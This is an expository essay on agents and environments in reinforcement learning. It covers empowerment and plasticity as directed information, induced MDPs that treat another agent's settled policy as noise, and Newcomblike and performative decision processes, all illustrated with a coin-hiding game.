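In these definitions, observing a fact means only having choices that depend on it. A bystander with only one option can therefore observe everything, since any conditional plan reduces to taking that option. An agent that picks both the box and the coin's location can observe nothing that varies. Each case is the transpose of the other. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* acknowledges that this is counterintuitive, because we might expect the bystander to see nothing and the all-powerful agent to know everything.

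A Cartesian frame takes the agent's free choice as basic, and after transposition the hider has the same freedom. This is freedom in the weakest of the three senses, which is that the model leaves something unset. The columns may not represent choices, since *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* suggests that we can read them as the agent's uncertainty about what its actions will lead to. The table is the same whether the hider still has two options or has already placed the coin without the agent knowing where.

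### Influence measured in bits

To compare how much each side influences the other, we need probabilities again. Entropy, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$, measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for something certain. Mutual information, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$, is how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Swapping $X$ and $Y$ doesn't change its value, so it can't show whether actions influence observations or observations influence actions.

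Directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, takes account of time. Suppose the moves come in the order $A_1, O_1, A_2, O_2, \dots$ for $n$ rounds. The information flowing from actions to observations is

$$I(A \to O) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_1,\dots,A_i\,;\,O_i \mid O_1,\dots,O_{i-1}),$$

and the information flowing from observations to actions is

$$I(O \to A) = \sum_{i=2}^{n} I(O_1,\dots,O_{i-1}\,;\,A_i \mid A_1,\dots,A_{i-1}).$$

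Each term measures how much one side's moves so far help predict the other side's next move, beyond what the other side's own past shows.

Empowerment is how much an agent's actions can influence its later observations. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced the idea in 2005, and Abel and colleagues define it as the largest information flow from actions to observations, $I(A \to O)$, that a given set of agents can reach in a given world. They define plasticity, how much observations can influence an agent's later actions, as the largest value of $I(O \to A)$ for a given agent over a set of worlds. For one agent in one world, there is nothing to maximise over, so the two quantities are the amounts of information that flow each way.

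In this example from the coin game, the agent makes a choice $A_1$, sees a result $O_1$ ("found" or "missed"), and makes a second choice $A_2$. It tosses a fair coin to choose the first box. For its second choice, it opens box 1 if it found the hidden coin and box 2 if it missed.

| Hider | Empowerment ($A_1$ to $O_1$) | Plasticity ($O_1$ to $A_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses box 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
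| Uses box 1 with probability 0.4 | 0.029 bits | 0.971 bits |
| Uses box 1 with probability 0.5 | 0 bits | 1 bit |

When the coin always stays in box 1, the agent's first choice fixes the result, which gives the agent 1 bit of control. The result also fixes the second choice, but anyone who knew the first choice could already have predicted both. When the hider chooses each box with equal probability, the first choice has no effect on the chance of finding the coin, and the result contributes a full bit of information to the second choice. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, knowing the first choice still leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty about the result, so the agent has only 0.029 bits of control.

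If the coin stays in box 1 for two complete rounds and the agent picks a box at random with equal odds each time, the agent has 2 bits of control. If the hider instead places the coin at random with equal odds, the agent still has at most 1 bit of plasticity, because the second result arrives after its last choice.

An agent can have more empowerment and earn less reward. If the coin is always in box 1, the agent that chooses by a toss finds it only half the time. An agent that always opens box 1 finds it every time, but has no empowerment by this measure because its action never varies. The same world would still allow up to 1 bit per round to an agent that varied its choices.

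### Each side's power is the other's plasticity

When agent and world are the same kind of function, exchanging their roles exchanges the formulas for empowerment and plasticity. Abel and colleagues conclude from these definitions that the agent's empowerment equals the world's plasticity, and the agent's plasticity equals the world's empowerment. In their example, Alice and Bob play poker, and each is the other's world. If Alice has more chips, she has more possible bets and so more ways to influence Bob, which allows him to be more plastic.

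The two quantities for one agent also compete. If they cover the same stretch of moves, starting from the first, they add up to the mutual information between all the actions and all the observations:

$$I(A \to O) + I(O \to A) = I(A;O) \le \min\big(n_O \log_2 |\mathcal{O}|,\; n_A \log_2 |\mathcal{A}|\big).$$

Here $n_O$ and $n_A$ are the numbers of observations and actions in the stretch, and $|\mathcal{O}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of possible observations and actions at each step. In the example with two choices, the one observation has two possible values, so the limit is 1 bit, which every row of the table reaches. An agent can still have high empowerment in one period and high plasticity in another.

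The connection between agent and world may impose a tighter limit on the sum of the two kinds of influence. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) shows that if everything linking actions and observations passes through an interface that carries at most $b$ bits, the sum cannot exceed $b$. An agent may use most of a narrow interface to control something easy and have little capacity left for evidence. Neither kind of influence is a good measure of knowledge. Csaky constructs one world where an agent with no empowerment perfectly identifies a hidden state, and another where an agent with many bits of empowerment learns nothing about what is hidden.

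Abel and colleagues point out that every agent in a deterministic world has zero plasticity. This follows from the formula for $I(O \to A)$. If the history and the action fix each observation, the agent's past actions already determine everything it has seen, so observations can't improve a prediction of its next action. Suppose a coin always stays in one of two boxes, but the agent doesn't know which. It opens box 1, and if the coin isn't there, it opens box 2 from then on. It is strange that the agent has zero plasticity in either case, since it has learned where the coin is.

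Now suppose a fair toss decides where the coin is hidden before the first round, and the coin then stays there. The same agent has 1 bit of plasticity in this world, because its first result could have gone either way. It behaves exactly as before, but the uncertainty is now in the world's odds, not only in the agent's mind. Abel and colleagues reply that a deterministic world offers an agent no alternatives to react to, and that a measure based on the agent's memories or beliefs could give a different answer. "Deterministic" here is relative to the history, so a hider who follows a randomly drawn list that the agent can't see still counts as random.

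Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has both empowerment and plasticity. But they also show that whenever one side of an exchange meets this condition, the other does too. When the hider uses box 1 with probability 0.4, the agent has 0.029 bits of empowerment and 0.971 bits of plasticity. Its world has 0.971 bits of empowerment and 0.029 bits of plasticity, though it might be only a random device and two boxes. Meeting the condition therefore shows that each side influences the other, but not which side is the agent.

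Plasticity is also a questionable thing to maximise by itself. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, show how to do so in an MDP. A Bellman equation expresses the best achievable value as an immediate gain plus the discounted value of what follows. Theirs starts from the last state $s$ and action $a$. The agent then sees a new state $s'$ and takes its next action $a'$:

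$$V^*(s,a) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a' \mid s,a,s')}{q(a' \mid s,a)} + \gamma V^*(s',a')\right].$$

The denominator $q$ is the probability of the next action, averaged over the possible new states. The expected logarithm is the information that the new state gives about that action. It is high if the new state is hard to predict and the agent responds differently to each possible state. The agent's responses to different states can't be chosen separately, because they all affect $q$.

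Lucas and Precup prove that some deterministic policy always solves the equation. In a two-state, two-action example, their algorithm converged to a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment, while the policy with the most empowerment randomised its actions. They also tested a grid with two rooms. In one, the agent could move as it liked, and in the other, every action sent it to a random place in the room. The agent headed for the random room, where it had more to react to, though its reactions had no effect. The equation only approximates the full definition, since it counts only the influence of each new state on the very next action. Some policies with equal value in the equation had different total plasticity.

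### What the exchange leaves unchanged

Swapping the names does not change which side the decision problem optimises. Solving an MDP means maximising over the policy $\pi$, and if we relabel the box-opener as the world, $\pi$ is still the box-opener's rule. To give the hider a choice, the modeller has to maximise instead over $p$, the probability that the hider puts the coin in box 1. If the opener always opens box 2, they find the coin with probability $1-p$. A hider who wants the opener to succeed should therefore choose $p=0$, and one who wants the opener to fail should choose $p=1$.

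The MDP doesn't specify which of these the hider wants, because its only reward belongs to the agent. Cartesian frames have no rewards, so transposing them doesn't raise this problem. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives both sides utility functions to show that the result looks like a table from game theory, but calls it "a bit weird" to think of the environment as having a utility function.

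Because the agent compares all its policies, a model of the world also has to cover actions that the agent may never take. This can make the model infinite, as in an example from Baltieri and colleagues where a hidden state is 0 or 1. One action resets the state at random, the other leaves it alone, and each observation is a noisy reading of it. A model that allows every sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because an agent that left the hidden state alone for a long time could collect more and more evidence about it. The infinite model is no longer necessary if the agent's policy is fixed to a controller that never leaves the state alone more than twice in a row. A joint model of this controller and its world needs only five states, and a world model restricted to what the controller can do needs six, including one for actions it would never take at that point.

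An MDP also restricts the world's behaviour more than the agent's. The agent's policy may depend on the whole history or change over time, but the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and they are stationary (the same in every round). Suppose the opener opens box 2 until it has missed three times, and then opens box 1 forever. This is an ordinary policy for an agent. But if the opener becomes the hider's world, the result of the previous round is no longer enough to predict its next move, and the modeller has to add the number of misses to the state. If the opener changed boxes on a schedule, the state would have to include the round number. The history-based definitions allow both sides to behave in these ways, so this part of the asymmetry comes from the definition of an MDP.

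## How another agent with a settled policy turns into noise

A modeller can put two agents in one world and still get an MDP for one of them by averaging the other agent's settled policy into the world's transition probabilities. The resulting model treats the other agent's choices the same way it would treat a roll of the dice.

### Summing the second agent out

Suppose that two agents act at the same time. The first takes action $a$, the second takes action $b$, and both actions affect what happens next. Let $P_{a,b}(s,s')$ be the probability that the next state is $s'$ when they take these actions in state $s$. The second agent follows a policy $\sigma$, so she takes action $b$ in state $s$ with probability $\sigma(b \mid s)$. To find the odds that the first agent faces, we weight each $P_{a,b}(s,s')$ by the probability of $b$ and add up the results:

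$$P^{\sigma}_a(s,s') = \sum_b \sigma(b \mid s)\, P_{a,b}(s,s').$$

These are the induced transition probabilities. The same weights give the first agent's expected reward, $r^{\sigma}_a(s) = \sum_b \sigma(b \mid s)\, r_{a,b}(s)$. Neither formula depends on the second agent's action, so together they define a single-agent MDP. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) calls it the "induced MDP", and *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) calls it the "averaged" MDP. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that an agent taking this approach treats the others as one more source of "noise".

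The first agent can compare its policies just as well after the averaging. It sees only the states and its own actions. To get the probability of such a history, we have to add up the probabilities of every sequence of actions that the second agent might have taken. Each of her actions appears in the factors for only one step, so we can do the sum separately at each step:

$$\Pr(h_t) = \mu(s_0)\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\left[\,\sum_b \sigma(b \mid s_i)\, P_{a_i,b}(s_i,s_{i+1})\right].$$

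The expression in brackets is the induced transition probability. Every history therefore has the same probability in the induced MDP as in the world with two agents. Every policy has the same value in both, so the best policy is also the same.

### Which policies allow it

The step-by-step sum works if the second agent's policy is fixed and depends only on the state that the first agent sees and, possibly, the first agent's current action, since $\sigma(b \mid s,a)$ fits into the formula just as well. She can't use memory that the state leaves out or change her policy partway through, as a learning agent would. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that an agent facing fixed policies can ignore the other agents and use a standard single-agent learning method, but adds that assuming fixed policies is often unrealistic.

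It also matters whether the first agent knows which policy it faces. Suppose one kind of hider moves the coin to the other box with probability 0.8 each round, another kind does so with probability 0.2, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to have met either. It should expect a move with probability 0.5 at first, 0.68 after seeing one move, and 0.76 after seeing two in a row. This probability depends on how often the coin has moved, so the coin's last location alone cannot serve as the state of an MDP.

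*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) handles this by treating the other agents' policies as a hidden part of the state, which turns the problem into a POMDP. Bighashdel and colleagues face the same problem when an opponent picks one of several complete policies at random before the game. They return to an MDP by assuming that the state contains all the relevant history. A theorem by the game theorist Harold Kuhn then lets them replace the initial draw with a probability for each action in each state. In the coin example, the state would have to include the number of moves and stays so far, and the probabilities would be the 0.5, 0.68 and 0.76 above.

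The history-based definition of a world needs no such repair. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) combine a world of many agents with the policies of all but one of them, then sum out everything the remaining agent doesn't see. The result, which they call its personal environment, gives probabilities for its next observation after any history, however much the other agents remember.

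### A hider who moves the coin four times in five

Suppose the agent knows that it faces the hider who moves the coin with probability 0.8. She chose the first box at random and makes each move before the agent opens a box. Opening either box shows the agent where the coin is, since a coin that isn't in one box must be in the other. The state can therefore be the coin's last location.

The hider's actions are "move" and "stay". Each has a certain result, so every $P_{a,b}(s,s')$ is 0 or 1, and all of the chance in the induced odds comes from her policy. The averaged rewards are:

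| Agent's action | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Open the box where the coin last was | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Open the other box | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 |

The agent should always open the box that didn't hold the coin in the last round, which earns it 0.8 per round. An agent that ignores the coin's last location earns only 0.5, whether it sticks to one box, alternates or chooses at random, because without that information the coin is equally likely to be in either box.

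The two agents also face different amounts of uncertainty. For the one that ignores the last location, the coin's position is like a fair toss, with an entropy of 1 bit per round. For the one that keeps track, the entropy is

$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}.$$

The other 0.28 bits look random only because the observer ignores the hider's memory. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* (Crutchfield and Feldman, 2001) shows in general how ignoring a process's memory makes it look more random. An observer who tallies pairs of successive locations and divides the entropy of the pairs by two gets 0.86 bits per round. With blocks of ten, the figure falls to 0.75. The excess over the true rate is 0.28 bits divided by the block length, so it shrinks towards zero as the blocks get longer.

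No record of past locations can reduce the remaining 0.72 bits if the hider makes an independent random draw each round, but she may not be drawing at random.

### Chance, hidden information or choice

Suppose moving the coin is worth 0.8 to the hider, and the effort it takes, measured on the same scale, varies from round to round, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. She knows the effort before she acts, and moves the coin whenever the effort is below 0.8. Anyone who knew the effort could predict her move with certainty, so for her there are 0 bits of uncertainty. The agent doesn't know the effort, so a decision she makes for a reason is chance from its point of view, with 0.72 bits of uncertainty.

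Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, used a similar idea to explain why players in a game might seem to randomise. He added small variations to each player's payoffs that the other players couldn't see. Each player then takes whichever action is better, but seems to the others to be choosing at random. On an older view, players randomise on purpose to keep an opponent from guessing their move. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* combines the two accounts in a model where each player has a private estimate of how likely the opponent is to find out their strategy.

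The number 0.8 would also fit a hider who follows a list drawn up before the first round. In *PEGASUS*, Ng and Jordan (2000) make any MDP or POMDP deterministic in a similar way. They add an endless sequence of random numbers to the initial state and use up one at each step, which lets them test different policies on the same sequences.

Many deterministic rules fit the same probabilities, but they can imply different outcomes if the agent had acted differently. Stuart Armstrong analyses this problem in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*. Two worlds are equivalent if a single agent could never tell them apart. They are counterfactually equivalent if several agents together also couldn't tell them apart, even when the agents act differently while every chance event is settled the same way for all of them.

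For example, suppose the coin was last in box 1, and the agent opens box 1 and doesn't find it. If a hider moved the coin before the agent chose, the agent would certainly have found it in box 2. But suppose instead that a trick cabinet places the coin only after the agent chooses, using a separate random draw for each possible choice. If the agent had opened box 2, the draw for that choice would have counted, and the agent would have found the coin with probability 0.8. The two worlds are equivalent because their transition probabilities are the same, but they are not counterfactually equivalent because the agent's chance of having found the coin in box 2 differs.

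Armstrong proves that every POMDP has a deterministic version that passes this stricter test, for any finite number of turns. The proof uses a table that lists the world's response to every action, in every state, on every turn. A table's probability is the product of the probabilities of its entries. In the new POMDP, a random draw at the start selects one whole table, which becomes a hidden part of the state and determines every later response. For the trick cabinet, the table has four entries per round, one for each combination of the coin's last box and the box the agent opens. In an example with five states, two actions and a single turn, this general construction produces nearly 490 million states, although Armstrong also gives a version with eight.

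An agent that knows the rules of the deterministic version can learn only about the initial state. When the coin moves, the agent discovers one more entry in a table that was fixed from the start, while in the original version it sees the result of a fresh draw. The agent has the same odds before each round in both versions, so a transition probability of 0.8 is no evidence for one description over the other, or about where a table came from. A hider could have chosen every entry carefully, and an agent that didn't know her plan might still give each entry the same odds as if it had been drawn by lottery.

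The draw of the table is as random as the draws it replaces and differs only in timing, so the theorem doesn't show that any real world is deterministic.

### What the average leaves out

The induced probabilities also combine the hider's policy with the effects of her actions. The next table compares three ways the coin could come to move with probability 0.8 and shows how two changes would affect that probability in each case. It assumes the payment is large enough to persuade the hider.

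| What moves the coin | Now | After someone oils the lids | After someone pays the hider to leave the coin alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hider who always tries, but whose lids stick one time in five | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| A hider who tries with probability 0.8 and always succeeds | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| A machine that moves it with probability 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The induced MDP is the same in all three cases. To fill in the last two columns, the modeller must know who or what moved the coin and, if it was a hider, what she was trying to do and why.

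An induced MDP also leaves out how well the other agent is doing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example from matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If both always show the same side, the first player wins every round, so always showing that side is optimal in the first player's induced MDP. That MDP doesn't include the second player's losses, which are a good reason to expect the second player to change policy.

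These omissions don't matter if the agent only needs to find the policy that earns the most against the hider as she now behaves. The averaging is harmless as long as her policy doesn't depend on which policy the agent adopts and doesn't change while the agent uses it. Averaging can also save a lot of work. Broda and Hogger (2006), in *Designing Effective Policies for Minimal Agents*, studied groups of very simple agents that all follow the same policy. They modelled one representative agent and treated what the others did as outside events, instead of modelling every agent's situation. Their predicted values for different policies were not exact but broadly matched simulations of the whole group.

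Bighashdel and colleagues record several agents playing together and use the same record to build an induced MDP for each of them. Each player is the agent in its own model and part of the noise in the others. The record comes from the players' present policies, so it may contain little about the situations a better policy would lead to. To reduce this problem, the researchers disturbed the players' choices while recording, which gave the best balance of accuracy and efficiency in their tests.

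*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes a case where a policy that was right for the average becomes wrong because the other player changes strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose one player defects with probability 0.75 every round, regardless of what has happened. The other learns, correctly, to defect every time. The first player then switches to tit-for-tat, copying the other's last move. Constant defection now brings constant defection in return, so the learned policy is no longer the best one. But tit-for-tat is also a settled policy, so if the modeller adds the learner's last move to the state, the same formula gives a new MDP, in which a learner who cares enough about later rounds should cooperate.

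## When the world reacts to the agent's policy

Treating a hider as part of the world, by averaging her choices into its probabilities, can fail in two ways. If she learns, the probabilities the agent faces change over time. If she anticipates the agent, those probabilities depend on its policy, so they aren't definite until it has one.

### A hider who learns

Suppose the hider who moves the coin with probability 0.8 wants to keep it from being found. She plays a hundred rounds a day. Each evening she sees that the agent has done well and lowers her probability of moving the coin by 0.1. The agent always opens the box that didn't hold the coin in the last round. It earns 0.8 per round on the first day, 0.7 on the second and 0.4 on the fifth, when it would do better to open the box that did. The hider's policy has changed, but the rules of the game and the agent's policy have not. *Policy-Conditioned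 Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that this instability removes the guarantee that standard single-agent learning methods will settle on a good policy.

Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, describes the agent's situation as a sequence of induced MDPs, one for each episode (here, each day). Within an episode the other agent's policy is fixed, so the averaging is exact. Between episodes the transition probabilities can change only as fast as that policy does:

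$$\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\big|P_e(s' \mid s,a)-P_{e-1}(s' \mid s,a)\big| \;\le\; 2D_e,$$

where $D_e$ is how much probability the other agent has shifted between its actions since the last episode, in the state where it has shifted most. Our hider shifts 0.1 each evening. Her first change turns the odds of "moved" and "stayed" from 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.7 and 0.3, a total change of 0.2, which is exactly the limit. Malenfant also derives a minimum lifetime for what the agent has learned. If most successful runs share some pattern of steps, the pattern stays common for at least a number of episodes that is inversely proportional to the other agent's learning rate. Halving that rate roughly doubles the guaranteed lifetime.

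The agent can easily misjudge the source of the drift. If its earnings fall while it is changing its own policy, either that change or a change in the other agent could be the cause, so Malenfant requires a fixed policy as a probe before attributing the drift to the other agent. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) distinguishes drift caused by another agent from drift in the environment itself. Lids that wear out with age loosen at the same rate whatever the agent does, whereas this hider changes its behavior because the agent keeps finding the coin.

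If the hider revises her policy after every round, even the day-by-day averaging fails. But as long as she learns by a fixed rule, she still fits the history-based definition of a world, because her odds depend only on what has happened so far. A hider who knows what the agent is disposed to do is harder to fit into that definition.

### Whether a player differs from an environment

Readers of Stuart Armstrong's forum post *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* argued about whether this distinction means anything. Armstrong's example has two states that look the same to the agent. In one state, action B earns $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while action A loses $R$ and leaves it there. In the other state, the effects of A and B are swapped. An agent without memory that always takes the same action loses $R$ on every turn except perhaps the first.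 One that chooses by a fair coin toss each turn averages 0, which is the best a memoryless agent can do. An agent with memory can alternate A and B and earn $R$ on every turn except perhaps the first.

So randomising here only makes up for a lack of memory. One participant in the discussion thought that an agent without memory limits never needs to randomise against an environment, because "the environment only adapts to your actions", whereas another player adapts to your strategy. A sceptic replied that a player also knows your strategy only from your actions, so the distinction between player and environment is arbitrary. The answer was that a player might be able to inspect your algorithm as well as observe your actions.

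The sceptic is right about a hider who sees only actions. Suppose she wants the agent to miss, so she puts the coin in whichever box the agent has opened less often, and uses box 1 when there is a tie. An agent that knows her rule can alternate between the boxes, starting with box 1, and find the coin every time. An agent that picks a box at random, with equal odds, finds it half the time. Even though the hider is trying to beat the agent, she is still an ordinary history-based world, so a deterministic policy is best against her.

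Suppose she can read the agent's program before each round, but can't see the results of its random choices in advance. She puts the coin in the box that the agent is less likely to open. If the agent opens box 1 with probability $q$, it earns the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$ on average. Every deterministic policy earns 0, and choosing each box with equal probability earns 0.5. Memory doesn't help, because she can read any rule that uses it.

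The distinction is therefore real, but "player" and "environment" are poor names for it because it depends on what information reaches the other side. A person who sees only the agent's actions counts as an environment, while a machine that reads the agent's program counts as a player. The difference can also shrink in a long game. If the agent opens box 1 with probability 0.9 in every round, the hider who only counts the agent's choices will soon use box 2 almost every time. The agent will then earn about 0.1 per round, as it would against the hider who reads its program.

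### Newcomblike decision processes

Programs that many people use are unusually easy to anticipate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Engineers run a trial in which each car decides at random every morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively that day. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way on both kinds of day. Journeys take longer on careful days, but the reduction in accidents outweighs this, so the engineers make every car careful. Other drivers soon learn that these cars avoid risks, and they cut in front of them and refuse to give way. Journeys become much longer than in the trial, and some of the gain in safety disappears.

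The trial correctly measured the effect of a careful day under a policy of mixing the two styles, but it couldn't measure the effect under a policy of being careful every day. To represent the difference, Bell and his co-authors define a Newcomblike decision process, which is an MDP whose transition probabilities $P_a(s,s';\pi)$ and rewards $r_a(s;\pi)$ may depend on the agent's policy $\pi$ as well as on its state and action. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which neither depends on $\pi$. The other drivers don't have to respond rationally, so the model also covers people who misjudge the risk of a crash.

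The name comes from Newcomb's problem, with its predictor and its closed box. In the version that Bell and colleagues use, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not which action it will draw from it. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent takes only the closed box. The expected rewards are:

| | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $10q$ |
| Take both | $10q + 5$ |
| Follow the policy | $q(10q) + (1-q)(10q+5) = 5 + 5q$ |

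For any given policy, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one, but the best policy is $q=1$, under which the agent never takes both.

Many learning programs are value-based, meaning that they estimate how much reward follows each action in each state and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner keeps exploring and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, in which every action taken is among the best available given that the agent is following that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so a learner that settles earns 5 when it could have earned 10.

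A learner that stops exploring could get stuck on the better policy, because it would no longer find out that taking both boxes pays more. That would be luck, and the learner could just as easily get stuck on a bad policy.

Every Newcomblike process in which the world responds continuously to the policy has a ratifiable policy, but the learner may never reach it. Suppose a hider reads the agent's policy and puts the coin in each box with probability equal to the agent's probability of opening the other box. Opening box 1 is then worth $1-q$ and opening box 2 is worth $q$, where $q$ is again the probability of opening box 1. This is a version of "Death in Damascus". The only ratifiable policy is to open each box with probability 0.5, which is also the best policy and earns 0.5.

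One common learner usually takes the action that looks best but tries another with a small probability $\varepsilon$, which it gradually reduces to zero. It never mixes the two boxes evenly, so it can't settle. When it nearly always opens box 1, the coin is nearly always in box 2. The learner eventually discovers this and switches, and then the coin switches too. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it earns only $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.02$ per round, even if it opens each box half the time in the long run. An agent that picks a box at random with equal probability each round also opens each box half the time, but it earns 25 times as much.

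Other learners choose each action with a probability that depends on how good it looks, and gradually become more selective. In simulations of a lopsided Death in Damascus, Bell and colleagues found that such a learner reliably reached the best mixture if it became selective slowly enough. But they also constructed a game with three actions where the learner almost surely never settles on a policy. The game's only ratifiable policy is to take each action a third of the time, and when the learner comes close to it, what it learns pushes it away. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, even the share of rounds spent on each action seemed to keep swinging, in longer and longer cycles. They conjecture that this share never converges.

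### Stable and optimal policies

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) started a parallel line of work on worlds that change in response to the policy in use. Its goal is a "stable" policy, one that is optimal in the MDP it brings about. The usual method is to find the best policy for the current odds, deploy it, let the world react, and repeat. This process converges when the world reacts smoothly and weakly enough. In the Newcomb example, it would lead to taking both boxes, because that is always the best choice given the current odds.

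An optimal policy here is one that earns the most reward after the world has reacted to it. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give a method for finding one. It tries slightly different policies and measures the reward each earns in the world that results, rather than comparing actions under the present odds. It then adjusts the policy in the direction that increases reward. They prove that the method gets close to an optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps, provided that the world reacts smoothly and that its reaction is weak compared with a bonus they add for randomising.

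Smoothness is a strong assumption when the world contains people who may suddenly change their minds. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops this assumption and lets the agent draw a policy at random at the start of each episode. A learner can then always reach a mixture of policies to which no small change looks like an improvement. But in some worlds, whatever the mixture, a policy that would visit quite different states offers a large improvement.

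Mandal assumes that the world reacts to the policy the agent has drawn, not to the mixture it came from. This matters in the coin game. Suppose that each morning the agent tosses a coin to decide which box to open all day. A hider who learns the result can hold the agent's earnings to 0, but one who knows only that the agent tossed a coin can't hold them below 0.5. So when we say that a world "reacts to the policy", we have to specify when in the agent's deliberation the world gets its information.

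### Friendly, indifferent and adversarial worlds

A Newcomblike process can react to the policy in any way at all. Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, describe a simple family of reactions with one number for each side. The agent has a baseline policy $Q(X)$ over its actions, and the world has a baseline $Q(Z)$ over its own. Each may depart from its baseline, at a price. If $P(X)$ and $P(Z)$ are the policies they end up with, and $U(x,z)$ is the agent's reward, the objective is

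$$J = \mathbb{E}[U(X,Z)] - \frac{1}{\alpha}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(X)\,\|\,Q(X)\big) - \frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Z)\,\|\,Q(Z)\big).$$

The quantity $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$ measures how far $P$ is from $Q$, and is 0 when they are the same. The parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly the agent and the world can react. When $\beta$ is positive, the world chooses $P(Z)$ to maximize $J$, so it helps the agent as far as the penalty for leaving its baseline allows. When $\beta$ is negative, the world minimizes $J$, working against the agent. The last term then has a plus sign, so departures from the baseline add to the $J$ that the world is minimizing. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the penalty for any departure becomes too large and the world keeps to its baseline.

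The world's best response to the agent's policy is

$$P(z)=\frac{Q(z)\,e^{\beta U(z)}}{\sum_{z'}Q(z')\,e^{\beta U(z')}}, \qquad U(z)=\sum_x P(x)\,U(x,z).$$

In the coin game, $U(z)$ is the probability that the agent opens box $z$. A friendly hider becomes more likely to put the coin in boxes the agent is likely to open, and an adversarial hider becomes less likely to. The agent's best response has the same form, with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. An opener who reacts to the hider can also be friendly or adversarial to her, depending on whether she wants the coin found. A one-round MDP is the lopsided case in which $\beta$ is 0 and $\alpha$ grows without limit, so the world's probabilities stay fixed and the agent chooses the best action given those probabilities.

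Ortega and Legg tested four "two-armed bandits", named after slot machines, which work like the two boxes. All four had a baseline of 0.4 for box 1 and 0.6 for box 2, and their $\beta$ values were 0, 1, −1 and −2 respectively. They held the agent's policy fixed by setting $\alpha$ to 0. In one set of 1,000 rounds, the agent chose a box by tossing a fair coin every time. In another, it opened each box 500 times in a predictable order.

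If the agent predictably opens box 1 and $\beta=-1$, the formula gives the coin a probability of $0.4e^{-1}/(0.4e^{-1}+0.6)\approx 0.20$ of being there. The other values follow in the same way:

| Bandit | β | Reward when predictably opening box 1 | Reward when predictably opening box 2 | Average with half the rounds on each | Fair toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
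| Friendly | 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial | −1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Very adversarial | −2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

A fair toss earns the same from all four because it makes $U(z)$ equal for both boxes. The exponential factors then cancel, leaving nothing in the agent's policy to exploit or reward.

Both ways of playing open each box about half the time. If the coin were in box 1 with some fixed probability $p$, the average would be $\tfrac12 p+\tfrac12(1-p)=\tfrac12$ for any $p$. So no fixed probability can produce an average of 0.28 or 0.72. The probability must have differed between rounds when the agent was bound to open box 1 and rounds when it was bound to open box 2.

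That doesn't show how the bandit knew. After the agent has opened box 1 many times in a row, a hider who only counts its past actions could cause the same drop. Ortega and Legg model a single round, in which the bandit already has information about the agent's policy, perhaps from spying. They suggest a sharper test, measuring the mutual information $I(\pi; z \mid x)$ between the agent's policy and the world's move, given the agent's action. Two agents might both open box 1 in their first round, one because it always does and the other because its coin toss came out that way. The adversarial bandit with $\beta=-1$ has hidden the coin in box 1 with probability 0.20 for the first agent and 0.40 for the second. The actions are the same and there is no history, so the bandit must have had some other information about the policies. In later rounds, the comparison would also have to hold the history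 fixed.

The agent's best policy depends on how the world reacts to it. Against the friendly bandit, the agent should always open box 2 and reveal this policy to the bandit, which earns 0.80. The same policy earns 0.36 against the adversarial bandit with $\beta=-1$. The best policy there is to open box 1 with probability about 0.4, which earns 0.51. As $\beta$ becomes more negative, the bandit comes closer to choosing the worst odds for any policy the agent adopts, which is what worst-case planning guards against.

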